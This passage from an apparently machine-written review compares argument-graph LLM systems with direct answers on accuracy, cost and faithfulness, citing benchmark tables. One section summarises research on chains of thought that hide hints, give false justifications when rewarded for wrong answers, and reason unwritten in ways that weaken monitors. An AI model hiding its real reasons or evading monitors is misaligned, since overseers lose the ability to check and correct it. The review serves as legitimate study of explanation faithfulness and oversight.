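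The proposal lists principles that a good ranking should satisfy. Besides monotonicity and balance, these include equivalence (two hypotheses with the same evidence rank equally) and dominance (given the same evidence against two hypotheses, the one with more or stronger evidence in favour never ranks lower). Yin and colleagues report that several existing semantics satisfy all four principles. They leave open whether any of these semantics is robust, meaning that small changes in the evidence don't cause large changes in the ranking. Neither the principles nor robustness protects against a badly built graph. Two equally good treatments can still rank differently because the model wrote better arguments for one of them.

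Turning evaluative AI into a ranking problem also creates a tension. Yin and colleagues treat the ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but a busy doctor may still treat the top item as a recommendation. To avoid this, a system could hide the numerical strengths and show only the arguments that apply to the patient. ArgEval's graphs would allow this, and the quality of the arguments would then matter more than the exact numbers. Neither paper tests how doctors choose with such a display, so the case for it rests on studies of other systems.

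### Whose values set the weights

When a treatment prolongs life but makes it harder, whether to choose it depends on how much each effect matters and to whom. In ArgEval, the language model sets the base scores after reading the guidelines. The scores therefore combine the guideline committees' priorities with whatever the model adds, and nobody can tell the two apart. The scheme's phrase "net medical benefit" presupposes that someone has already made the trade-off. The constructed descriptions omit what the patient wants, and the labels follow rules that one oncologist reviewed.

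Amgoud's separate values for certainty and importance could let a decision reflect the patient's priorities. Suppose a treatment would prolong survival (certainty 3) but cause lasting fatigue (certainty 4). For a patient who gives survival an importance of 5 and energy an importance of 2, the lower-value rule gives the supporting argument a strength of 3 and the opposing one a strength of 2. If another patient gives survival 3 and energy 5, the supporting argument stays at 3 but the opposing one rises to 4. The doctor can supply the certainties and the patient the importance values, and neither has to agree with the other's judgement. With a single base score, the two patients would appear to disagree about the facts.

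This separation matters more when many patients share the same graph. A correction about tumours in the thalamus should apply to every patient with such a tumour, but a preference for fewer weeks of treatment belongs to one person. If a doctor records that preference by lowering a base score in the general graph, the advice changes for every later patient. ArgEval could treat the preference as another detail of the case and attach a condition to the relevant arguments, but someone would first have to ask the patient. Vasileiou and colleagues assign this work to people, who set the goals and interpret the risks according to their values. A person can also recognise when a conclusion that follows correctly from the graph is still unacceptable.

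## Whether the formal step improves accuracy

Most accuracy figures so far come from researchers testing their own methods, each on different data and against different baselines. Han and colleagues ran the same tests on several methods, using recent models. They found that ArgLLM and ArgRAG often did worse than simply asking a model, and designed two systems to do better, Qnt-Arg for debates and Qlt-Arg for retrieved documents. They also tested their own designs, but they reported enough variants to show where the accuracy comes from.

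### How Qnt-Arg works

Qnt-Arg predicts the outcome of a real debate from its transcript. The root is a claim such as "the side in favour won", and the system works in five steps:

1. For each speaker, a language model reads the whole transcript and that speaker's own statements. It writes one argument from the speaker's position and declares whether the argument supports or attacks the claim.
2. For a second layer, the model takes each speaker's position again and writes one supporting and one attacking argument. Each can target any argument in the first layer.
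3. The model scores every argument for validity and, separately, every link. The link's score becomes its edge weight.
4. A second model reads the transcript and estimates how likely the claim is to be true. This estimate is the root base score.
5. An edge-weighted version of DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and 0.5 or more counts as "true".

Suppose the claim is that the petitioner, the party that appealed, won a US Supreme Court case, and the second model gives the claim a score of 0.45. The argument from the petitioner's lawyer has a base score of 0.8 and an edge weight of 0.9, so it counts as 0.72. The opposing lawyer's argument has a base score of 0.7 and an edge weight of 0.6, so it counts as 0.42. The difference of 0.30 raises the claim's score to 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.615, which changes the verdict from "false" to "true".

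The second model is a decision model, a new kind of language model that Willison (2026) describes in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*. It takes text as input but returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing a reply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market*, most such models are adapted from an existing lightweight model. Han and colleagues use one called Perplexity Decider for the debates and another, Jev, for retrieved documents. For everything else, they use DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its extended reasoning mode switched off.

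### Results on debates

The test has 2,186 claims from six sources. The CMV claims concern whether a thread of replies changed the original poster's view. The claims from DebateArt and the Chinese dataset CEDAR concern which side won, and those from IQ2 concern which side gained more of the audience. The Supreme Court claims concern whether the petitioner won, and the Wikipedia claims concern whether editors decided to keep, delete, merge or redirect a page. The researchers removed announcements of the outcome from the transcripts.

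The table gives accuracies in per cent. The numbers of claims follow from the published percentages.

| Method | CMV (498) | DebateArt (94) | CEDAR (489) | IQ2 (105) | Supreme Court (500) | Wikipedia (500) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 68.5 | 70.2 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 77.0 | 97.4 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek, chain of thought | 69.3 | 70.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 81.6 | 97.6 | 75.6 |
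| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 69.1 | 74.5 | 60.1 | 56.2 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 76.4 |
| Decider alone | 70.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 76.6 | 97.8 | 77.0 |
| ArgLLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 64.6 | 87.4 | 65.7 |
| ArgLLM, depth 2 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 48.6 | 65.2 | 83.6 | 64.6 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 1 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 80.2 | 97.8 | 78.3 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 2 | 70.9 | 76.6 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 97.8 | 78.4 |

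ArgLLM was about nine points less accurate than a direct answer, perhaps partly because it used a neutral root, which lowered accuracy by almost six points on average in tests by Freedman and colleagues. A scored root might have recovered a similar amount here, but ArgLLM would still have been less accurate than the direct answer.

Qnt-Arg had the highest overall accuracy. At depth 2, it got 31 more claims right than Decider alone, and 22 of those came from the Supreme Court cases. On those cases, a majority vote over five ordinary DeepSeek answers got 13 more claims right than Qnt-Arg. On IQ2 and Wikipedia, Qnt-Arg and Decider got the same number right. Han and colleagues report no significance test. A net gain of 31 would be statistically significant only if the arguments changed fewer than about 250 of Decider's verdicts.

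### What each part contributes

Han and colleagues also ran Qnt-Arg with parts changed or removed. The table gives overall accuracies at depth 2.

| Root base score | Scoring of arguments and links | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | Separate, by DeepSeek | 78.4 |
| Decider | One joint score, by DeepSeek | 76.7 |
| Decider | By Decider | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek | Separate, by DeepSeek | 75.3 |
| Neutral | Separate, by DeepSeek | 74.8 |
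| Neutral | One joint score, by DeepSeek | 72.4 |

Most of Qnt-Arg's lead over DeepSeek's direct answer comes from adding the second model. When DeepSeek also supplied the root base score, accuracy was 75.3%, less than a percentage point higher than with its direct answer and slightly lower than with chain of thought. A designer with only one model would therefore have gained very little from the arguments.

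With Decider at the root, only the full version did better than Decider on its own. In the other two versions, adding arguments slightly lowered accuracy. The best version's lead may be partly luck, because the researchers compared all these versions on the same claims. Averaging the two models' direct estimates, without arguments, is a simpler way to use both. Han and colleagues report only that this scored below 78.4%, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the arguments.

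Basing the arguments on the debate's speakers matters more for accuracy than how the arguments are scored. With a neutral root and joint scores, Qnt-Arg computes its verdict just as ArgLLM does, yet at depth 2 it reached 72.4% and ArgLLM 64.6%. The main difference is that Qnt-Arg's arguments follow the speakers' positions, and a debate with many speakers yields many arguments. Counting how many speakers' arguments supported the claim and how many attacked it was right 71.8% of the time. Using separate scores and the semantics raised this to 74.8%, and that three-point gain is probably the best estimate of what weighing the arguments adds to counting them.

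These debates also test something different from claim verification, because the correct answer is usually whoever persuaded an audience or a court. An argument's persuasiveness is therefore close to what the system has to predict, whereas it is a distraction when the question is factual, such as whether Spain banned Kepler's works.

### A fixed rule against a judge

When DeepSeek judged the complete graph itself, including Decider's estimate, its accuracy at depth 2 was 75.1%, compared with 78.4% for the fixed rule. It scored 73.9% when given only the texts of the arguments.

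The judge with the full graph could have scored 77.0% by simply repeating Decider's estimate, so it must have overruled good estimates more often than bad ones. The rule must start from the estimate and can adjust it only according to the arguments. Much of the rule's lead may therefore come from staying closer to a good estimate, so the lead is weak evidence that it weighs arguments better. The gap is smaller without Decider's help, with 74.8% for the rule with a neutral root and 73.9% for the judge that saw only the texts. A judge with extended reasoning switched on might also have done better than either.

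*Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and Zhu, 2026) finds that plausible misinformation easily misleads models acting as judges on questions of knowledge, and that their ability to tell good reasoning from bad is fragile under pressure. A fixed rule does not remove these weaknesses if such a model supplies the base scores.

The case for using a program is much stronger where the task has an exact answer. Bąba (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested a language model's ability to check argument graphs for structural faults, such as arguments that support one another in a circle. The model found nearly all the faults, but it also objected to almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input. An exact check is faster and has neither problem. There is no exact answer to how much one argument should count against another,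 so a rule for weighing them can be consistent and still be wrong.

### Comparing arguments in pairs

A model can also do part of the judging while a formula does the rest. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has a judge model compare every supporter of a claim with every attacker and pick the more persuasive of each pair. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the wins and losses into strengths. If two arguments have strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, the first should win 80% of their comparisons. ART averages each argument's strength with the score the judge gave it in isolation, and then applies DF-QuAD.

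In one example, a supporter and an attacker have equal scores, so the claim stays at 0.5 and the system returns "false". The judge prefers the supporter, which moves the supporter's score to 0.7 and the attacker's to 0.4, and the verdict becomes "true", which is correct. With only one argument on each side, the judge's preference will often determine the verdict.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested ART and ArgLLM on the three sets of claims from the original ArgLLM study, using four small models and the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows their results for trees of depth 1, as percentages averaged over the three sets.

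| Models | Direct answer | Chain of thought | ArgLLM | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models alone | 59.2 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
| Small models write, Llama 70B judges | – | – | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama 70B alone | 79.5 | 80.1 | 68.2 | 74.7 |

In the middle row, the small models were more accurate than with their own chains of thought once a larger model, Llama 70B, scored their arguments. That comparison can make an argumentative method look successful, but anyone who can run Llama 70B as a judge can also ask it the question directly, and its direct answers were 12 points better than ART in that row.

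When Llama 70B was used alone, its direct answers were more accurate than its answers with ArgLLM or ART on all three sets. ArgLLM lost 11 points on average, much more than Freedman and colleagues found with a scored root. The tie at 0.5 in the example suggests that Wadhwa and colleagues used a neutral root, which would explain part of the difference. ART, which compares arguments in pairs, lost less than half as much as ArgLLM. Since both methods finish with the same formula, much of ArgLLM's weakness seems to come from having the model score each argument in isolation.

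In most other recent tests, using arguments at best roughly matched the accuracy of direct answers. Inference-time argumentation, by Freedman and colleagues, matched direct answers only after training, and only two of ArgEval's 16 variants beat the plain version of their own model. Gorur and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with direct answers. The most favourable result is from *ARGORA*, though its lead over a majority vote disappeared with a stronger model.

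### Confident and uncertain estimates

Han and colleagues also grouped the debate claims by Decider's confidence before any arguments were counted. Where Decider gave one of the two answers a probability of at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The published accuracy loss of 0.63 percentage points for this group implies that it contains about 1,270 claims, or 58% of the total. On the other 900 or so claims, the arguments produced a net gain of 39 correct verdicts, or just over four percentage points.

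The formula makes confident estimates hard to overturn. A root at 0.55 falls below the threshold if the combined attack exceeds the combined support by a little over 0.09, but for a root at 0.9 the difference must exceed 0.44. The arguments therefore had to be very one-sided to reverse a confident estimate, and these reversals were still wrong more often than right. One possible reason is that a model can produce one-sided arguments about a balanced case.

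A designer could keep the confident estimates and use arguments only for the rest. On these claims, that would have raised accuracy from 78.4% to about 78.8%, and more than half of the claims would have needed no generated arguments. The confidence cut-off of 0.8 comes from the same results, so it would need testing on new debates.

### Qlt-Arg and conflicting passages

Qlt-Arg, the system from the spicy pepper example, lets the more credible of two contradictory passages attack the other. It then gives the final model a list of the passages accepted under grounded semantics. In these tests, DeepSeek finds the contradictions, leaving out uncertain pairs, and gives the verdict. Jev scores each passage's credibility, and passages with equal scores don't attack each other.

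Attacks only run from higher-scoring passages to lower-scoring ones, so the graph has no cycles and nothing can attack the highest-scoring passage. If Jev gives a bad source the highest score, grounded semantics will always accept it.

The table gives percentage accuracy with ten passages. CONFACT comes from *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, AVeriTeC contains real-world claims, and DeepFact-Bench uses passages from a web search. Judging by the percentages, CONFACT has about 610 claims and the others have 200 each.

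| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no documents | 78.6 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek, reading the passages | 78.2 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| Jev, reading the passages | 76.3 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| ArgRAG | 68.7 | 62.3 | 79.5 |
| ArgRAG with edge weights | 69.2 | 68.8 | 81.0 |
| Qnt-Arg | 69.5 | 76.4 | 84.0 |
| Qlt-Arg | 80.3 | 77.9 | 82.0 |
| Qlt-Arg, filtered | 78.4 | 80.5 | 84.0 |

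ArgRAG did worse than DeepSeek reading the same passages on all three datasets, by 3.5 to almost 16 points. It also did worse than DeepSeek answering without documents. In the original tests, ArgRAG beat both kinds of baseline, but the older models used there mostly became less accurate when they read the passages, whereas DeepSeek gained ten points on AVeriTeC from reading them. ArgRAG reduces each passage to a label, which may have protected weaker models from confusing text but discards information that a better model can use. Edge weights recovered some of the lost accuracy on AVeriTeC but little on the other two datasets.

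Qlt-Arg keeps the full text, and its results are much closer to those of plain reading. Its formal step often changes nothing, because grounded semantics accepts every passage in 73% of cases on CONFACT, 82% on AVeriTeC and 93.5% on DeepFact-Bench. In a graph without cycles, any attack excludes at least one passage, so in these cases the system had found no contradiction between passages of different credibility. That is surprising for CONFACT, which comes from a study of conflicting evidence, and DeepSeek may have missed some contradictions.

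The filtered version uses Qlt-Arg only when the semantics excludes a passage, and otherwise lets DeepSeek read the passages as usual. It beat plain reading by 0.2 to 3.1 points on every dataset, with either five or ten passages. With ten passages, it produced about eight more correct verdicts (one on CONFACT, five on AVeriTeC and two on DeepFact-Bench) among the roughly 210 cases where the semantics excluded a passage. The formal step may well help when sources conflict, but eight claims are too few to be sure.

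Han and colleagues offer more evidence for this from CONFACT, where Qlt-Arg beat Jev's reading of the passages by 8.5 points when the semantics excluded a passage and by only 2.5 points otherwise. But DeepSeek gives Qlt-Arg's final answer, so its own reading is the fairer baseline, and against that the pattern reverses. Unfiltered Qlt-Arg got about 12 more CONFACT claims right than the filtered version, and the entire gain came from cases where the semantics had accepted every passage. The list of accepted passages could not have helped the model in those cases, though the credibility scores could have.

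In a test on CONFACT that removed parts of the input, DeepSeek was right 78.2% of the time with neither the scores nor the list, 78.5% with the scores alone, 76.7% with the list alone and 80.3% with both. The list lowered accuracy when used alone. When every passage is marked "accepted", a model may treat them all as reliable, although the label means only that the system found no conflict.

### What the extra calls buy

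Decider reads a transcript and estimates the outcome in one call. Qnt-Arg's graph for the debate about performance-enhancing drugs includes at least eight speakers, so depth 2 requires at least 24 calls to write arguments, each with the whole transcript as input, followed by at least 24 scores for the arguments and 24 for the links. Across the full test, Qnt-Arg at depth 2 raised accuracy from 77.0% to 78.4%. Depth 1 achieved nearly all of that gain with a third as many arguments, and the second layer added two correct verdicts out of 2,186.

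ART grows even faster. With two supporters and two attackers for every statement, a tree of depth 2 requires writing and scoring 20 arguments, then comparing 20 pairs. Wadhwa and colleagues note that a system can make many of these calls in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. More calls didn't reliably improve accuracy. ART's average accuracy with Llama 70B fell from 74.7% to 59.1% when they added a second layer with one argument on each side.

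Decision models could make the scoring cheap. Willison reports that Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens for input and nothing for output, and can answer many questions about a document in parallel. Scoring a long transcript of 20,000 tokens would cost less than a tenth of a cent. But a generative model would still have to write the arguments. In the debate test, having the decision model do all the scoring also lowered accuracy to 76.5%, below what that model achieved with no arguments.

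The same low price also makes a single reading by Jev a stronger alternative. With ten passages, it was half a percentage point less accurate than filtered Qlt-Arg on AVeriTeC, a difference of one claim out of 200, and two points more accurate on DeepFact-Bench. Someone who wants only the most accurate verdict for the money would do better to start with a direct answer from a good model, and pay for arguments when that model is unsure or its sources contradict one another.

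## Whether the arguments explain the decision more faithfully than chain of thought

On most tests, a direct answer from a good model is about as accurate as an argument graph and costs much less. The case for the graph therefore depends largely on whether it gives the real reasons for a decision. The ArgLLM, ITA and ARGORA papers all claim to do this better than free-text reasoning. There is good evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful, but some of it comes from tests that an argument graph might also fail.

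### What models leave out of their reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then became more likely to choose (A) for the next question, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Freedman and colleagues cite this work when they argue that a chain of thought may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

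In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two newer models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to a Brazilian news report, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

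These percentages measure only whether the model names the hint, which is a strict standard. Exame also describes a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint that the answer is C might lead a model to recall facts that favour C. If the model writes those facts and reasons from them, those steps contribute to the answer even though they never mention the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

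Both sides can be right, because they ask different questions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between why a model gave an answer and what steps it took to get there. A chain of thought can record the steps accurately and still omit what caused the model to take them.

A plausible chain of thought can also mislead its reader. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, in which one model checked records of another model's violations. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The published results don't include the number of records or explain the difference. In other research, reading the reasoning helped to find problems.

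### Reasoning that models don't write down

A more recent concern is that models need to write out less and less of their reasoning. Much of the research on this measures monitorability, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as how well monitors can catch an AI system. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought can find only what the model wrote there.

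AISI researchers used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) had already warned in May that AI systems might become harder to monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

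OpenAI researchers found a similar trend in their models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in model architecture and to lower perplexity (more accurate text prediction). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Since developers want lower perplexity anyway, the trend is likely to continue unless they counteract it.

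The OpenAI study also found that some kinds of training make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. That models can do this doesn't show that they use it to deceive. The Russian business site Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Defenders of chain of thought reply that when a model can't solve a problem without written reasoning, its answer depends on that reasoning. If it needs several pages of algebra, for example, a reader can learn something from those pages. Some evidence supports this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though this takes more compute. In the AISI tests, recent models were better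 than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. However, monitoring can fail even when the model needs the written reasoning.

This reply gives little support to chains of thought about ordinary claims. To judge whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, a model mostly has to recall facts, and it can give a verdict without writing anything first. Its chain of thought may contribute to the verdict but doesn't have to. The same is true of the arguments in an ArgLLM tree, because the model could already have an answer before it writes the first argument, in the sense that it would give that answer if asked directly.

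### The argument for faithfulness by construction

The designers of argument-based systems don't claim that their models are more honest. They claim that the structure of the system makes the explanation faithful. For ArgLLM, the argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually determined the output.
2. A fixed rule computes the verdict from the links, the base scores of the arguments and the root base score, and uses nothing else.
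3. The explanation consists of that rule and those inputs.
4. Therefore, the explanation states what determined the verdict.

Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, a chart of simple tests that a program follows to classify a case. The tests applied to a case explain its classification because the program did nothing except follow them.

Unlike with an ordinary chain of thought, anyone who has the graph and all its starting scores can recompute the verdict without access to the language model, and they will get the same result every time. If a system reports a verdict that doesn't follow from its graph, the error is easy to prove.

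Recalculation works only if the explanation includes every input. Freedman and colleagues' introductory diagram of ArgLLM leaves out the Kepler claim's starting score. The system had this score, so the fault is in the presentation, but it shows that an explanation can omit the input that mattered most.

The fixed rule also limits how an outside influence can affect the verdict. If the prompts contained a hint that the Kepler claim is false, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and the root were neutral, the hint could change the verdict only by changing the arguments or their scores. It might lower the supporter's score from 0.85 to 0.60, which would reduce the claim's score to 0.45 and change the verdict to "false". A user would see the 0.60 and could check the arithmetic, but would not see the hint. If researchers counted an explanation as faithful only if it named the hint, this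 graph would fail, as would a chain of thought that omitted it.

A fixed final step does not by itself make an explanation useful. Suppose a model writes a chain of thought that ends in "true" or "false", and a program copies the last word as the verdict. The text fully determines the verdict, but only through its last word, so the reasons before it could be irrelevant. ArgLLM improves on this because every argument's score has a known effect on the calculation. How much this helps depends on whether the scores reflect the arguments.

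### How far the guarantee reaches

The semantics receives numbers and links, but no text. Replacing the sentence about the past controversy over Kepler's works with nonsense would not change the verdict if its score stayed at 0.85. The guarantee therefore covers the statement "a supporter at 0.85 outweighed an attacker at 0.70", but not "the claim is probably true because Kepler's works were controversial", which is how a user will naturally read the tree. The second statement is faithful only if the supporter scored 0.85 because of the controversy.

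The comparison with a decision tree is weakest at the inputs. A decision tree for patients might test age and blood pressure, which come from outside the tree. In ArgLLM, a language model supplies the inputs after reading the claim that the system has to judge. A closer comparison is a tree that uses a doctor's rating, from 0 to 1, of how serious the case looks. The doctor gives this rating after already choosing the treatment. The tree would still correctly describe how the rating led to the treatment, but it would leave out the doctor's earlier choice.

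A model could fit a graph to an answer in a similar way, without any intention to deceive. It could write a good argument for its answer and a poor one against it, then score both accurately. It could also write two equally good arguments and give the one for its answer a higher score. When the model chooses how many arguments to write, it can write more for one side. Freedman and colleagues prompt ITA, their trained system, for as many arguments on each side as the model judges "correct and applicable", so the model's view of the claim is bound to affect the count.

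The ITA results suggest that the number of arguments on each side partly reflects the verdict, because accuracy was better than guessing even when every argument had the same base score. This need not mean that the model settled on an answer first and then wrote arguments to fit it. True claims often have more good arguments in their favour, so a model would produce more supporting arguments for a claim it judges true whether or not it started from its answer.

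Training on verdicts increases the risk that the arguments don't faithfully explain the decision. ITA's scorer may learn to recognise true claims instead of good arguments, and the reward for the argument writer doesn't depend on whether the model would have reached the verdict through those arguments.

The scores also come without reasons. ArgLLM prompts the model only for a likelihood, and ITA's prompt forbids "any additional text or explanation", so a user can't see why the argument about controversy got 85%. Asking the model to justify the number would produce a short chain of thought about the score, which might not be faithful either. A second layer of arguments explains why an argument's final strength differs from its base score, but each new argument has its own unexplained base score. The number of unexplained argument scores rises from two in a full tree of depth 1 to six in a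 full tree of depth 2.

A scored root adds another unexplained number, the model's direct answer, which usually has the most influence. With a root of 0.71, as in the Kepler example, the attackers' combined strength must exceed the supporters' by about 0.30 to change the verdict. Scored roots usually make claim verification more accurate, so designers have to choose between more accurate verdicts and verdicts that the arguments explain. They could at least report what the verdict would have been with a neutral root. For Kepler it would still have been "true", so either the arguments or the direct answer alone would have been enough to produce that verdict.

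In some systems, the rule doesn't determine the final verdict. The table lists what produces the verdict in each design and what the graph doesn't explain.

| System | What produces the verdict | What the graph doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, neutral root | Fixed rule | Why the model wrote these arguments and gave them these scores |
| ArgLLM, scored root | Fixed rule | The same, and the model's direct estimate of the claim |
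| ArgRAG | Fixed rule, or the model's direct answer if it finds no relevant passages | Why the model chose these labels, and any direct answer |
| *ARGORA* with the override | Fixed rule, sometimes after a judge's view has led to an edit | Why the experts wrote these arguments, why the orchestrator gave these scores to the arguments and to the answers at the roots, and the judge's preference |
| Qlt-Arg and ArgCheck | Language model that reads the accepted evidence | How the model used the evidence |

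Qlt-Arg and ArgCheck don't guarantee that the argument graph determines the decision, because the final model can ignore the graph. Their graphs are evidence of what the model read, but they don't show whether it influenced the decision.

ARGORA's override is a less obvious case. The system deletes a link so that the judge's answer wins, and a user who repeats the calculation on the edited graph will find it correct, even though the link is missing only because of the judge. To tell whether the explanation is faithful, the user therefore needs to know where the graph came from as well as whether the calculation is correct. ARGORA partly addresses this by including override decisions in its report, so a user can compare the original and edited graphs, but it doesn't explain why the judge preferred the other answer.

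### Whether the claim was ever broader

Defenders can reply that they never claimed more. In the ITA paper, Freedman and colleagues describe the prediction as "faithful, by construction, to the arguments and scores determining the verdict", and elsewhere call this property procedural faithfulness. *ARGORA* similarly limits its causal explanations to the explicit decision mechanism, meaning the graph and the rule. People don't expect a decision tree to explain why a patient's blood pressure is high, so it may seem unfair to expect an argument graph to explain its input values.

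This is a good defence of those statements, but a less convincing defence of the comparison with chain of thought. In the original ArgLLM paper, Freedman and colleagues begin by complaining that language models can't explain their outputs "in a way that reflects their 'reasoning' and knowledge". That standard concerns what happens inside the model, and Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought fall short of it. A graph's faithfulness to a formula doesn't show that the graph meets this standard.

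The comparison changes if both methods are judged only on the step from written reasons to a decision. In the original ArgLLM experiments, a separate language model call turned the chain of thought into a verdict. Nobody can calculate the result of that call or say how much each sentence contributed to it, so the graph has an advantage at this step. Neither method guarantees that the written reasons faithfully reflect the model's knowledge.

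The graph also divides the unexplained part into small pieces, such as one score for one short argument, that researchers can test separately. A chain of thought several pages long is much harder to divide this way. The lack of a guarantee for writing and scoring is therefore partly due to a lack of experiments.

### Tests for the scores

The simplest experiment swaps the arguments and keeps the claim fixed. A researcher would replace the supporting argument about Kepler with an irrelevant fact, such as his place of birth, still label it as support, and ask for a new score. A second version would keep the argument and add a hint that the claim is false. The hint doesn't make the past controversy less real or relevant, so a scorer that responds to the argument should barely change its rating. The table uses invented scores to show how two extreme kinds of scorer would behave.

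| What the scorer sees | Scorer that responds to the argument | Scorer that starts from an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Past controversy, as support | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Kepler's birthplace, as support | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Past controversy, as support, with a hint that the claim is false | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The first row is all that a user of ArgLLM normally sees, and it can't distinguish between the two scorers.

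The ranking test for ITA was a mild version of the swap, and the prompted scorer did well enough on it to show that its scores depend on the text. But a ranking doesn't show how much they depend on it. A scorer that gave four arguments of decreasing quality 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 would rank them perfectly, even though the text changed the score by only 0.03 and something else determined the rest. A better measure would be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the argument's text rather than from the claim and the side the argument is on.

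Researchers could also check whether the model's direct answer predicts the scores by asking for its confidence in each claim in a separate call and comparing that with the difference between the supporters' and attackers' combined strengths. Existing accuracy figures aren't enough to determine this. On MedClaim, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly and 74% of the time with a neutral root at depth 1, so the two verdicts could agree on anywhere from 59% to 89% of the claims. The tree therefore doesn't always reproduce the direct answer, but the differences could still be random noise added to an answer the model already had.

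A strong correlation would prove little by itself, because good scores and good direct answers should both tend towards the truth. The informative claims are those the model gets wrong when asked directly. If its scores still favour the better arguments on these claims, the arguments are contributing to the decision. If the scores favour the wrong side, a researcher could have people or an unrelated model rate the same texts. If those ratings favour the right side, the model's direct answer probably biased its scores.

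### Tests for the arguments

Testing the writing stage requires comparing arguments written by different models. Suppose two models disagree about a set of claims when asked directly. Each writes arguments for and against every claim, and a third model scores all the arguments without being told which model wrote them. If the verdict from a model's arguments usually matches its direct answer, the model has put that answer into the arguments, even if every score is fair. If the verdict stays the same whichever model writes the arguments, the graph depends less on the writing model's direct answer.

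A related test is to run the whole system again with one argument forbidden, which would show whether the verdict depended on that argument. ARGORA's method of deleting a link shows what an argument contributed to one graph, but without that argument the model might have written another in its place. In the Kepler tree with a neutral root, deleting the supporter lowers the claim from 0.575 to 0.15, so the supporter looks indispensable. But if a model that is forbidden to mention the controversy writes a new supporter and rates it 0.80, the claim ends at 0.55 and the verdict is still "true".

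Research on chain of thought offers a more general measure, the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train models to write reasoning that is informative in this sense. Their method needs no correct answers and no monitor, and it made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

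A researcher could hide an argument graph's scores and have a separate model predict the system's verdict, first from the claim alone and then from the claim and the arguments. If the arguments don't improve the predictions, a reader learns nothing from their text about how the system decided. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because an argument that begins "This claim is clearly false" reveals the verdict without being the reason for it. This test therefore works best together with the swaps.

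All these tests leave some doubt about what influenced the model, which researchers can remove by planting the influence themselves. Bakker and Anwar tested their method partly on models they had deliberately altered. Researchers could similarly train a model to favour any claim that mentions a particular country, then have it judge claims both with a chain of thought and with an argument graph. People unaware of the training would read one kind of explanation or the other and try to identify what influenced the verdicts. If they found the planted preference more often from the graphs, that would be direct evidence that the graphs explain a model's decisions better.

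## How a person can challenge a decision

A user can change the score a model gave an argument, such as 0.9, without knowing why the model chose it. Designers of argument-based systems see this as another advantage over free-text reasoning, and it holds even if the original scores don't reflect the model's real reasons. How useful it is depends on whether people can find the mistakes in an argument graph and correct them without adding new ones.

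### What a user can change

Suppose ArgLLM judges the earlier claim that milk is good for a cough, with a neutral root. The supporting argument, about the traditional remedy, scores 0.7, and the attacking argument, about the lack of scientific studies, scores 0.9. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.40, so the verdict is "false". The table shows the effect of six changes, each made on its own.

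| Change | New strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| Lower the attacker's score to 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Attack the attacker with a reply rated 0.6 | 0.67 |
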